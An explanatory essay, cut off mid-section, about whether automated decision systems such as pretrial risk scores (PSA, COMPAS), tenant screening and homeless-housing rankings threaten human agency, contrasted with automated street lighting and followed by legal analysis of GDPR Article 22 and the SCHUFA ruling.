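# Human agency and life-changing decisions made by computer systems

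## Whose control is lost when a computer decides

Courts, landlords and public agencies use software to help decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, whether an applicant gets a flat, and whether a family receives a benefit. A program is an *automated decision system* if its output settles, or feeds into, a decision that a person would otherwise make. The term covers both a controller that turns on a city district's street lamps at dusk with nobody watching and a program that gives a judge a number to consider. Where the output only advises a person who formally makes the decision, the arrangement is called *decision support*. Writers on the subject usually group systems that advise with systems that decide. Green (2022), who studies government algorithms, writes of systems that "make or inform" decisions, and the digital-rights group EFF has a similar definition. Such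 systems are common in government. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the privacy group EPIC found that 20 agencies in Washington, D.C., use AI and automated decision-making for decisions such as who receives public benefits or gets into public housing.

Many people think that a jail or housing decision made by a computer threatens human agency but that the lamp schedule does not. Some proposals already rely on a similar contrast. *A Line in the Sand* (Center for Justice Innovation, 2025) calls for a moratorium on AI in decisions about detention or release before trial, but welcomes software that summarises case notes or suggests services for a client. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) limits its scepticism to decisions about people and mostly sets aside fields such as manufacturing and agriculture, though it concedes that a decision about a thing can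 sometimes matter a great deal to a person. Others see more of a continuum. *The Future of Human Agency*, a blog post by Gustafson, quotes a comment by Micah Altman, a researcher at MIT, who listed office temperature, the interest rate on a loan and bail after an arrest together as things that opaque algorithms increasingly govern.

### Agency, autonomy and delegation

In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2023) defines autonomy as a person's effective capacity to govern herself and divides it into two parts, authenticity and agency. *Authenticity* requires that her beliefs, values and reasons be her own and not the product of manipulation. A social media feed that exploits a user's weaknesses damages authenticity. *Agency* requires that she can act on her beliefs, values and reasons by making choices and taking charge of important parts of her life, so she must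 have meaningful options. Imprisonment damages agency even if the prisoner's values remain his own.

Jail and housing decisions therefore bear mainly on agency. Prunkl lists several ways AI could harm it. People may lose opportunities, as when a racially biased algorithm keeps patients from health care, or basic freedoms, for instance through mass surveillance. They may lose the competence to decide if they routinely hand their decisions to machines. They may also suffer paternalism, where somebody overrides their will for their own good. Her test for agency is whether using a system limits basic liberties or opportunities, or stops people from carrying out decisions of practical importance to their lives. Detention before trial limits a liberty, and a refused tenancy removes an opportunity. A lamp that comes on at 6:40 instead of 6:50 ordinarily does neither. The test makes the common intuition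 somewhat more precise, but Prunkl leaves developers, policymakers and citizens to decide which liberties and opportunities count.

How independently a machine runs is a poor guide to how much it threatens human autonomy. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI*, argues that engineers use "autonomous" for systems that operate without human control, and that this property has no inherent link to people's autonomy. The examples here support her argument. Few people mind a lamp controller that runs for months untouched, while many are alarmed by a program that scores defendants, even though it may only advise a judge. Prunkl attributes the risk mostly to how people use a system and in what setting, along with the unpredictability of some systems.

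*Delegation* means handing a decision to another decider while keeping the power to take it back. Prunkl argues that delegation does not in itself reduce a person's autonomy, provided that she does it voluntarily and with informed consent. In her example, which involves no computers, Sarah is unusually busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping. She tells him, "Choose what you want", and he buys what he likes best or what he thinks she might need. John makes every choice that Sarah would have made in the shop, yet she has hardly given up her autonomy, since nobody forced her to ask him and she doesn't have to eat what he brings home. Prunkl applies this conclusion to AI almost unchanged.

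Prunkl then considers a harder case, in which Sarah cannot find the time at all and has to ask John. Sarah's choice looks less voluntary, but Prunkl does not conclude that she has lost her autonomy. Everyone depends on other people, electricity and much else, so if autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it. Prunkl's test is whether the dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. She does not say what makes it so, and this matters for housing. An applicant may sign a form that lets a landlord run her details through a screening program. If every landlord in town asks for the same signature, she is much closer to the Sarah who has to ask John than to the Sarah of the original case, and her consent does little to show that the arrangement is legitimate.

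Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, made a point close to Prunkl's when interviewed for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017). He said people do not mind machines making decisions, but "we want to have decided that they are the ones making those decisions". For example, the person in charge of a walking robot does not choose where each foot lands, but has accepted that the machine will handle footsteps as long as it stays within some higher-level command. Greene thought this arrangement would become harder to maintain once machines behaved in open-ended ways. An employer who asks an assistant to solve a problem does not have to tell the assistant not to murder anyone or spend all the company's money, because the assistant already knows. Greene asked how anyone could delegate something to a flexible machine without delegating everything.

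Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Conn also interviewed, gave a different explanation for people's tolerance. He said machines already run power plants and electric grids and coordinate traffic lights, and people are content as long as the decisions are ones they would have made themselves with enough intelligence, data and time. They want to step in only when their decision would differ from the machine's. This explanation is more plausible for street lamps, where the controller does roughly what residents would have done. Hardly any resident chose the controller, so Greene's condition, applied person by person, fails for the lamps as well.

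### Which humans decide to delegate

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), an ethical framework that draws together six earlier sets of AI principles, made chosen delegation into a general rule called the "decide-to-delegate" model. Under this model, humans should always keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves, deciding where necessary and delegating where an overriding reason, such as efficacy, outweighs the loss of control. Any delegation should also remain reversible, just as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. This second requirement goes beyond the Sarah example, where Prunkl asks only how the delegation began.

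The word "humans" is ambiguous. Prunkl observes in a footnote that it could refer to all humans, or to users, operators or citizens, and that the model's demands on design and governance differ radically depending on which is meant. Floridi and colleagues had already seen part of this problem. They note that the capacity to decide, and to decide again, is unequally spread across society, and they ask whether "we" are the patient who receives the treatment or the doctor who prescribes it. They answer that it depends on who "we" are, because a small fraction of humanity designs technologies that transform the lives of nearly everyone else.

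In a bail hearing the two roles belong to different people. The *deployer*, here the court, chooses to use the system. The *decision subject*, here the defendant, is the person the decision is about. A court that adopts a scoring program has chosen to delegate, and it can reverse that choice by dropping the program. The defendant did not choose to delegate and cannot reverse the court's choice. The bail system therefore satisfies the model of Floridi and colleagues if "humans" means deployers, but violates it if "humans" means decision subjects. The same distinction applies in housing, where the landlord or housing agency is the deployer and the applicant is the decision subject.

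Missing consent cannot fully explain the difference between bail and street lamps, because the residents of a lit street did not delegate the decision either. The lamp schedule also differs from a bail decision in that it is not about anyone in particular and leaves each resident's options much as they were. Much of the disagreement between the competing views is over which of these two differences matters.

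Like defendants and applicants, the officials who used to decide may lose control, even if they keep their titles. Altman expected that people would stay "in the loop" for the most high-profile decisions and might even have final authority, but that most of their information would consist of automated analyses and summary scores. They could then do little except flag the most obvious anomalies or add some noise. The loss of competence that Prunkl describes could also affect officials, since a judge who stops assessing defendants unaided may get worse at it. Some officials may welcome the change. In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham use cases from criminal sentencing and the evaluation of schoolteachers to describe what they call laundering one's agency, in which people use an algorithm to distance themselves from a morally suspect act. An official who does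 this deliberately gives up control and leaves the person affected by the decision with nobody to blame.

The public can lose control as well. EPIC complains that state and local governments outsource important decisions to private companies without public input or oversight, and a policy that voters could once have debated may end up inside a vendor's product. To address this loss, Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm in a decision, with empirical evidence for any human oversight it promises. The justification would then need democratic review and approval before the agency could adopt the system. The street lamps are relevant here too, since a city can hand its lighting to a contractor without asking anyone.

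A measure that protects one of these parties may do nothing for another. Letting a judge overrule the program gives the judge control, but the defendant has no more than before. Voters might approve a harsh scoring system by a large majority, and the public would then control a system used to jail people who had no say in it.

### What experts have expected

Surveys of expert opinion have tended to ask about "humans" without making these distinctions. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports the best known, a canvass by Pew Research Center and Elon University. In the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, it asked 540 technologists, researchers, business people and activists whether, by 2035, designers would build AI systems so that humans could easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of these, 56% said no and 44% said yes. Those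 who said no often argued that the powerful firms and governments behind the systems had little reason to give individuals more control, or that people prize convenience and would go on accepting decisions from systems they cannot inspect. Those who said yes expected regulation, changing norms and market pressure to give people that control.

One respondent, J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, rejected the framing. He wrote that in 2035, as in 2022, society would be asking which humans are in control, whether they understand the consequences of the systems they operate, and whether anyone will hold them accountable for failures. His reply points to the main weakness of the headline figures, since a respondent who pictured a judge and one who pictured a defendant could agree about every fact and still give opposite answers. The sample was also nonrandom,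 so the percentages describe only the people who replied, not experts in general.

Elon has asked related questions since. Of the 301 experts in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025), 44% expected more negative than positive change in people's individual agency by 2035, and 29% expected the reverse. US adults were more pessimistic when the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked them about this, with 49% expecting mostly negative change and 11% mostly positive. The sample was 1,005 people, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Elon University's *Poll* announcement. For the newest canvass, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, invited more than 4,000 experts and heard from 386. Of those, 56% expected that AI,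 once significantly more advanced, would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and loss of agency was the leading worry in their written answers. The 56% from 2022 was for a different question, so the match is a coincidence, and this sample was also nonrandom. The canvasses and the poll show how widespread the worry is, but they do not measure whether people have lost control.

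### The baseline problem

People can lose control to a computer only if they had it before. In an article on bail, the Minneapolis Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, describes the case of a defendant named Keith White. A judge set his bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent the next 83 days in jail before his trial. A human made that decision, and White had no more control over the judge than he would have had over a computer. The same is true of most people whom institutions judge, such as tenants assessed by a letting agent or claimants assessed by a caseworker. Many of the experts in the 2022 canvass said that people have always let others decide for them, or had to accept the decisions of tribal and national authorities, religious leaders and bureaucrats.

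Altman took the comparison further, describing opaque and changeable commercial algorithms as replacements for bureaucrats' rules that were themselves complex and obscure. Both algorithms and human institutions make mistakes, inherit bias and can seem capricious, but he thought the algorithms often do better, at least on what is easy to measure. An auditor can also rerun a program and trace its steps, which is not possible with a judge's reasoning. If this is right, automation might even increase someone's control, though more likely an auditor's or an agency's than that of a man in White's position.

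Solove and Matsumi argue that software changes the nature of the decision, because it leads the decider to favour facts that come as numbers and cannot at present bring in emotion or moral judgement. If so, the defendant loses the chance of a hearing that considers other facts and includes emotion and moral judgement, even if he never controlled the judge. How much this loss matters depends on how often human judges in crowded courts provide such a hearing. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* that freedom requires an adequate degree of autonomy and agency and also that nobody dominate the person, and that algorithmic systems can threaten either condition. On this account, one can object to a bail system because of the power it gives to those who run it, however much control the defendant had before. A sceptic can reply that human judges dominate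 people too, and that no one has a special claim to a human decision.

Anyone who distinguishes computer decisions about bail from those about street lamps on the basis of human agency has to explain what White would have lost if a computer had set the same $7,500 bail.

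## How jail, housing and street-lighting decisions are automated

When a court uses software to help decide a case like Keith White's, a judge still signs the order. The software produces a *risk score*, a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or fall behind on rent. Landlords and housing agencies also use risk scores, often with less human review before a decision takes effect. Automated street lamps operate without risk scores or human approval.

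### Jail before trial

Many US courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed for defendants awaiting trial. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an initiative that helps courts adopt the PSA, researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. They looked for the facts that best predicted whether people released before trial would miss court or be arrested again. The PSA uses nine such facts to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

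The Public Safety Assessment scores defendants on nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. In New Orleans, intake staff score people between booking and their first appearance before a judge, according to the Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024). Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) limits scorers to adult criminal and court records and forbids them to use anything the defendant tells them. Once a court has issued a warrant for a missed hearing, a defendant who missed it because he was in hospital generally gets the same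 points as one who fled. His lawyer can explain the absence to the judge, but this does not change the score.

Anyone can calculate a defendant's scores from the point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). An invented example is a 22-year-old man whom police have arrested for a nonviolent theft. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one court date six months ago. He has no felony or violent convictions, no older missed court dates and no earlier sentence to jail or prison, so the remaining factors add no points.

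| Fact about the defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | not counted | 2 | not counted |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not counted |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **no flag** |

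PSA scores are not percentages. In the places where researchers developed the PSA, people with the lowest score succeeded about 90% of the time, meaning they came to court or stayed free of arrest. A court that adopts the PSA does not know its own success rates until it has used the tool for a while and measured them. Officials therefore have to decide how to treat defendants who score a 5 before they know how often local defendants with that score miss court or are arrested.

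They make that decision by writing a table that matches scores to recommendations. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) does this in twelve steps. The early steps recommend against release for certain charges, such as murder and some gun offences, whatever the scores. Later steps do the same for anyone with a 6 on either scale, or with a violence flag and a violent current charge. None of these steps applies to the invented defendant, whose theft is serious enough to make him legally eligible for detention, so his recommendation comes from a grid that pairs his two scores. A 4 for failure to appear and a 5 for new arrest lead to release at the third level of monitoring, with a phone call every other week and an in-person meeting every other week.

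If he had been 23 at his arrest, he would not have received the two points for age. His total for new arrest would have been 5 instead of 7, and his score 4 instead of 5. The grid would have put him on the second level, with one call and one meeting a month.

A change in his record could matter more than his birthday. If he had two earlier arrests with charges still pending, instead of the one in the example, his PSA risk scores would be the same, because the PSA records only whether any charge is pending. But New Jersey has a separate step for people with two pending arrests, which would change his recommendation from monitored release to "No Release Recommended". The difference comes entirely from a policy that people in New Jersey chose and can revise quickly. After the state created the offence of home invasion burglary in October 2024, the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2024) took about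 five weeks to issue an order on arrest warrants for it and a revised framework that recommends against release for anyone facing that charge.

Other places write different tables. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises leaving detention out of the table because federal and state law determine who may be detained, and the table applies only after a judge has decided to release someone. In New Jersey, however, a high score can lead to a recommendation to keep the defendant in jail. Local officials can write their own tables, but *PSA Core Requirements* (2022), from the same organization, forbids them to change the scoring factors, the points or the conversion to the final scales.

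In New Jersey, a prosecutor who wants a defendant detained must request it. The judge makes the final decision and can depart from the recommendation in either direction. The guide lists what a judge should weigh besides the scores when setting conditions of release, including the severity of the charge, what the lawyers and any victims say, and the defendant's job, family and housing. Judges keep their *discretion*, the freedom to depart from a rule because of the facts of one case, but the guide advises courts to limit the kinds of situation that justify an exception, because too many exceptions would make decisions inconsistent.

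Mistakes enter mostly through the records. The scoring manual describes a person who is 21 according to the jail's system and 31 according to the state's. Because the person's adult arrests span ten years, the scorer should use the older age. An error of this kind could mean about one extra call and one extra meeting a month for the invented defendant, but his lawyer can catch it at the first hearing by checking the score by hand against the published tables. If prosecutors change a charge from violent to nonviolent, staff rescore that part, but neither correction can undo time already spent in jail.

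### A risk score at sentencing

The best-known risk score used in sentencing is COMPAS, a commercial tool that Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. It draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview, so it covers much that the PSA excludes, such as employment, housing, drug use and criminal associates. The report shows three bars, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) classifies scores of 1 to 4 on the failure-to-appear scale as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe treats the weights used in the scores as a trade secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation by hand.

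COMPAS became famous through the case of Eric Loomis. Rubel, Castro and Pham recount in *Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing* (2021) that in February 2013 Michael Vang fired a shotgun twice from a stolen car into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Vang and Loomis later crashed the car into a snowbank and ran. Prosecutors said Loomis had been driving during the shooting. Loomis said he had joined Vang only afterwards, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the other charges but let the judge consider them at sentencing.

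A report prepared for the judge included Loomis's COMPAS results, which showed a high risk on all three measures. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The judge imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in confinement and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

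Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the secrecy of COMPAS kept him from testing its accuracy, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. The justices answered the secrecy argument by saying that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as how often police had arrested him, and dispute the resulting scores. Such a check can reveal false inputs, but it does much less to help a defendant who thinks the program gives a true fact too much weight.

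The court partly accepted the second argument. COMPAS compares an offender with a group of people who have similar histories, and it cannot identify which members of a high-risk group will reoffend. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision would score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases. The justices concluded that a judge could consider the score alongside other information, but that a sentence would raise constitutional problems if the score were the deciding factor.

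Wisconsin courts may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may consider it when judging whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but not as the deciding factor. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a score must warn the judge, among other things, that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

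Loomis lost because his judge later said that he had used the score only to corroborate his findings and would have passed the same sentence without it. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. The rule against determinative scores is hard to enforce this way, since the main evidence of a score's influence is the judge's own account, given after someone has complained. A judge might sincerely but wrongly believe that he would have reached the same result without the score. Rubel and colleagues think the use of COMPAS wronged Loomis even if his sentence was appropriate.

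Wisconsin continued to use the tool elsewhere in the system after the decision. In its reentry report for fiscal year 2025, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections describes using COMPAS from intake onwards to assess a person's risk of reoffending. The assessment affects which programmes the person enters and how closely officers supervise them. These uses are closer to what Northpointe intended, and they are far less disputed than the tool's use in sentencing.

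### Choosing tenants

Landlords who screen applicants by computer usually buy the service from a specialist company. The applicant supplies a name, a date of birth, past addresses and often a Social Security number. The company searches credit files, eviction filings and criminal records, and its software identifies which belong to the applicant. Public court records often lack a Social Security number, so the software matches them on name and date of birth. A strict matching rule misses records under a former name, while a loose one attaches strangers' records to the applicant. Jails can confirm identity more easily because they hold the person and can take fingerprints.

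Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing aid after a screening company's report, based on a loose match, attributed another person's crimes to her. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), Cathy O'Neil credits a housing official with resolving the error. The official went through the records with Taylor and found that one of the offenders had a tattoo that Taylor lacked. *Human review*, a person's check of a system's output before or after it takes effect, worked here because the official met Taylor in person and took the trouble to look. Other companies held similar errors about Taylor, which she had to pursue separately.

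After matching, many companies condense the records into a score and compare it with a minimum. The landlord may see little more than the score and the word "accept" or "decline". If a landlord rejects someone because of such a report, federal law requires the landlord to tell the applicant which company supplied it. The applicant can then dispute errors, and the company normally has 30 days to investigate. By then the landlord may well have let the flat to somebody else.

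Even when a record is matched to the right person, it can still produce a result that the applicant thinks is unfair. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, under which a public agency pays part of the rent directly to the landlord. SafeRent Solutions, a screening company, gave her a score of 324 and recommended declining her application. She offered references showing that she had paid her rent on time for years, but the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening result.

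Louis and others brought a class action against SafeRent in 2022. They claimed that its score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent, but did not account for vouchers, which guarantee much of the payment. They argued that this disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic applicants, in breach of fair housing law. SafeRent replied, among other things, that it could not be liable for landlords' decisions. In 2023 a federal judge allowed the main claims to proceed.

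The parties settled before trial, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent paid more than $2.2 million and admitted no wrongdoing. It also agreed not to give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for applicants with vouchers for five years, unless an outside body acceptable to the plaintiffs had validated the score. Landlords can still obtain the underlying records on these applicants, but they now have to read the records and decide for themselves, and their decisions may be no more generous.

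Louis's case also shows how two organisations can each deny making a decision. SafeRent said the landlord decided, and the management company said it could not change SafeRent's result. It is more plausible that the management company could have accepted Louis but had a policy of never overriding SafeRent's result than that both were right and nobody decided.

### Ranking homeless people for housing

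Many US communities put homeless people who apply for housing in a shared queue and use a scoring tool to decide who comes first. For years the most common tool was the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). A worker asks each applicant mostly yes-or-no questions about topics such as time spent homeless, emergency room visits, arrests, violence and health. In a widely used version for single adults, the answers add up to a score between 0 and 17. People who score 8 or more are recommended for permanent housing with support services, those who score 4 to 7 for shorter-term help with rent, and those who score lower for no housing programme.

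The VI-SPDAT, like the PSA, is scored by simple addition. Its weakness is that people have to disclose painful or incriminating facts to a stranger, and those who don't get a lower score and wait longer. Researchers also reported that it tended to give people of colour lower scores than white people. OrgCode, a consultancy that helped create the tool, announced in late 2020 that it would phase it out, although some communities kept using it.

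In 2020, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, switched to a statistical model for deciding which homeless people get priority for housing. The model uses records the county already holds to estimate how likely a person is to suffer serious harm over the next year if they stay homeless. It counts events such as a psychiatric hospital stay, time in jail or frequent emergency room visits as signs of harm. People no longer have to recount their worst experiences to get a place in the queue, but they also have less say over what the county considers. Someone who has just moved there may have too few records for the model to score, so staff need a separate questionnaire for such people.

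A high risk score helps a person seeking housing, whereas in court it counts against him. A history of arrests that would add to a man's PSA points as a defendant might move him up the queue for a flat. Whether he gets one depends as much on how many homes are available as on his score. Someone ranked fortieth gets a home in a month when fifty are free, but not in a month when only ten are.

### Switching on the street lamps

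A street lamp is usually switched on by a timer or a light sensor. A timer can store the lamp's latitude and longitude, calculate sunset for each date and turn the lamp on a fixed number of minutes later. A light sensor turns the lamp on when daylight falls below a set level. Engineers choose a different level for switching off and add a short delay, so that passing clouds or headlights do not make the lamp flicker. A dimming schedule may then cut the output, perhaps to half power between midnight and five in the morning.

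Suppose an engineer sets a street-lighting sensor to turn the lamps on when illumination falls below 35 lux. A storm at four in the afternoon lowers it to 30 lux for several minutes, and the lamps come on two hours early. No one approves this or needs to. The calculation uses no facts about residents, although some cities have added cameras to their lamps, which raise questions that a simple light controller does not.

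If the sensor gets dirty, the lamp burns all day until a resident complains or a maintenance crew notices. The repair is cheap, and the city loses only some electricity. A dimming schedule that leaves a busy crossing too dark is more serious, because a pedestrian could be hurt before engineers correct it.

### What the computer decides

"The computer decides" is literally true of the street lamps. People chose the threshold in advance, but only the controller acted at four o'clock on the day of the storm. In a New Jersey jail case, the phrase describes a small part of the process. Clerks and police create the records, the PSA's developers set the points, the state's courts wrote the grid, and a judge makes the order. Software may fetch the records and add up the points, which a clerk could do on paper.

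Tenant screening can be more like street lighting than like jail decisions in how much the computer decides. Staff at Louis's management company could have read her references, but the company said the screening result was final. How much a computer decides therefore depends less on how many people are involved than on whether any of them is allowed to change the result, has the information to do so, and sometimes does.

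| Case | Who delegates | Does the input describe a person? | Does a human act before the effect? | How people find and undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA before trial | The court | Yes: age, charges and court records | Yes, a judge orders release or detention | The defence checks records against public tables; staff rescore; days in jail are lost |
| COMPAS at sentencing | The court, using a corrections department's tool | Yes: criminal file and interview | Yes, a judge passes sentence and must give independent reasons | The defendant can check his answers but not the weights; an appeal may take years |
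| Tenant screening | The landlord | Yes: credit, eviction and criminal records | Sometimes; the landlord may simply follow the recommendation | The applicant disputes the report, often after the flat has gone |
| Ranking for homeless housing | The local network of agencies | Yes: interview answers or public records | Usually, since staff fill vacancies from the ranked list | The person or a caseworker asks for a new assessment; time in the queue is lost |
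| Street lighting | The city or its contractor | No: time, location or daylight | No, although an engineer sets the rule beforehand | Residents or crews report a fault; engineers reset the controller |

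## The line drawn by the size of the effect on the person

Most laws on automated decisions reserve human control for decisions that can have a serious and lasting effect on a person's life, and let software make the rest. This distinction reflects how much the harm from errors varies. A failed light sensor wastes some of a city's electricity, but if a clerk attaches the wrong record to a defendant, the defendant can spend weeks in jail. The same mistake in a screening report can make an applicant permanently lose the chance to rent a flat.

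Supporters of this view can answer the question about Keith White by arguing that 83 days in jail justifies having someone who can review the case and change the result, whereas ten minutes of lamplight does not. They don't have to claim that a computer would have taken more from him than the judge did.

### Why the stakes might settle the matter

Some decisions determine whether a person can make many others. A man in jail, for example, cannot go to work, collect his children from school or look for a cheaper flat. The size of a decision's effect on a person is therefore a fairly direct measure of how much agency it puts at risk. Prunkl's test, which concerns basic liberties and decisions of practical importance, is close to a test of how much is at stake.

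The cost of mistakes supplies another argument. Suppose that reviewing a decision costs *c*, that a wrong decision costs the person *L*, and that review puts right a share *r* of all decisions, after subtracting any that it makes worse. Review is then worth its cost when

*r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an official's check costs $40 and corrects one decision in a hundred. The check pays for itself whenever a mistake costs the person more than $4,000. A family that spends two months in a motel after a wrongful refusal could easily lose that much. A lamp that stays on through a storm wastes only a few cents of power, so it is not worth paying an engineer to approve each switching. The argument holds only if *r* is above zero, meaning that human reviewers do catch some mistakes.

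US courts reasoned in much this way before risk scores were a concern. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could cut off a family's welfare payments, because a recipient who was wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let officials stop disability benefits before a full hearing, because those benefits did not depend on poverty, a recipient who eventually won would get back pay, and he could apply for other aid in the meantime. The justices weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the value of extra procedure, and the cost to the government. These correspond roughly to *L*, *r* and *c*.

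A rule about stakes is also easy to apply in advance. A landlord knows she is deciding who gets a home even if she doesn't know how her screening software works. Officials' time is limited too, so a city that made staff sign off on every trivial output would leave them less time for cases in which somebody could lose a home.

### Severity, reversibility and the chance to go elsewhere

The *stakes* of a decision are how much the decision subject could gain or lose and how hard a mistake is to undo. Severity is the most obvious part. Jail is worse than a monthly phone call to a supervising officer, and losing a home is usually worse than paying a larger deposit.

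Whether an effect is reversible can matter as much as how severe it is. A court can refund a wrongly imposed fine, but it cannot give White back his 83 days. Many decisions can be reversed only for a time. A screening company can correct an applicant's report, but this helps little if the landlord has already let the flat to someone else.

The third component is whether the person can go elsewhere. A defendant cannot take his case to a more lenient court. An applicant for a flat may have many landlords to try, which makes any single refusal less serious, but only if the landlords decide separately. Suppose each of five landlords has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same program and data, it is 1 in 10. Real screening companies fall between these extremes, since they use different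 software but search many of the same records. The stakes of one refusal therefore depend partly on what other landlords do, and the landlord who refuses her may not know that.

European regulators have used similar criteria. In guidelines revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, advised that an effect is significant if it could seriously influence someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, be long-lasting or permanent, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. It added that the same treatment can affect people very differently. Someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans may take one and fall deeper into debt, while a wealthier person hardly notices the advertisements. This makes it difficult for lawmakers to write one rule for both.

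### Article 22 and the score that counted as a decision

The best-known legal version of the stakes view is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Lawyers often divide this test into two conditions, one about how little humans do and the other about how much is at stake for the person.

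The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) counts the existence of a "decision" as a third condition. That condition was central to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the first case in which the Court interpreted the article, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) recounts. The judgment is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scores were in dispute.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ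 appealed. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. Under that reading, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision, and she could not have obtained one from the bank, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

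SafeRent and the management company that turned down Mary Louis each disclaimed the decision in much the same way. The CJEU's approach depends on how the recipient of a score behaves, whatever the two firms call their roles, so a screening score that a landlord almost always follows would be a decision in its own right. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin justices accepted the judge's own account of how little the score had mattered. The CJEU instead relied on what banks do across many applications, evidence that depends less on one person's memory.

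The judgment leaves some uncertainty about scores that a decision-maker follows often but not nearly always, because the CJEU set no percentage. A bank that rejects half of its low-scoring applicants after reading their files may or may not be drawing strongly on the score.

An automated decision with grave effects can be lawful under Article 22. The CJEU reads the article as prohibiting such decisions in principle, even if nobody complains, but there are three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under any of these exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, put forward a point of view and contest the result. For most people, the article's practical benefit is therefore the right to bring in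 a human after the decision has been made.

### Britain's rewrite and the EU's proposed one

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. The new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026, keep the threshold of legal or similarly significant effects. They define a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

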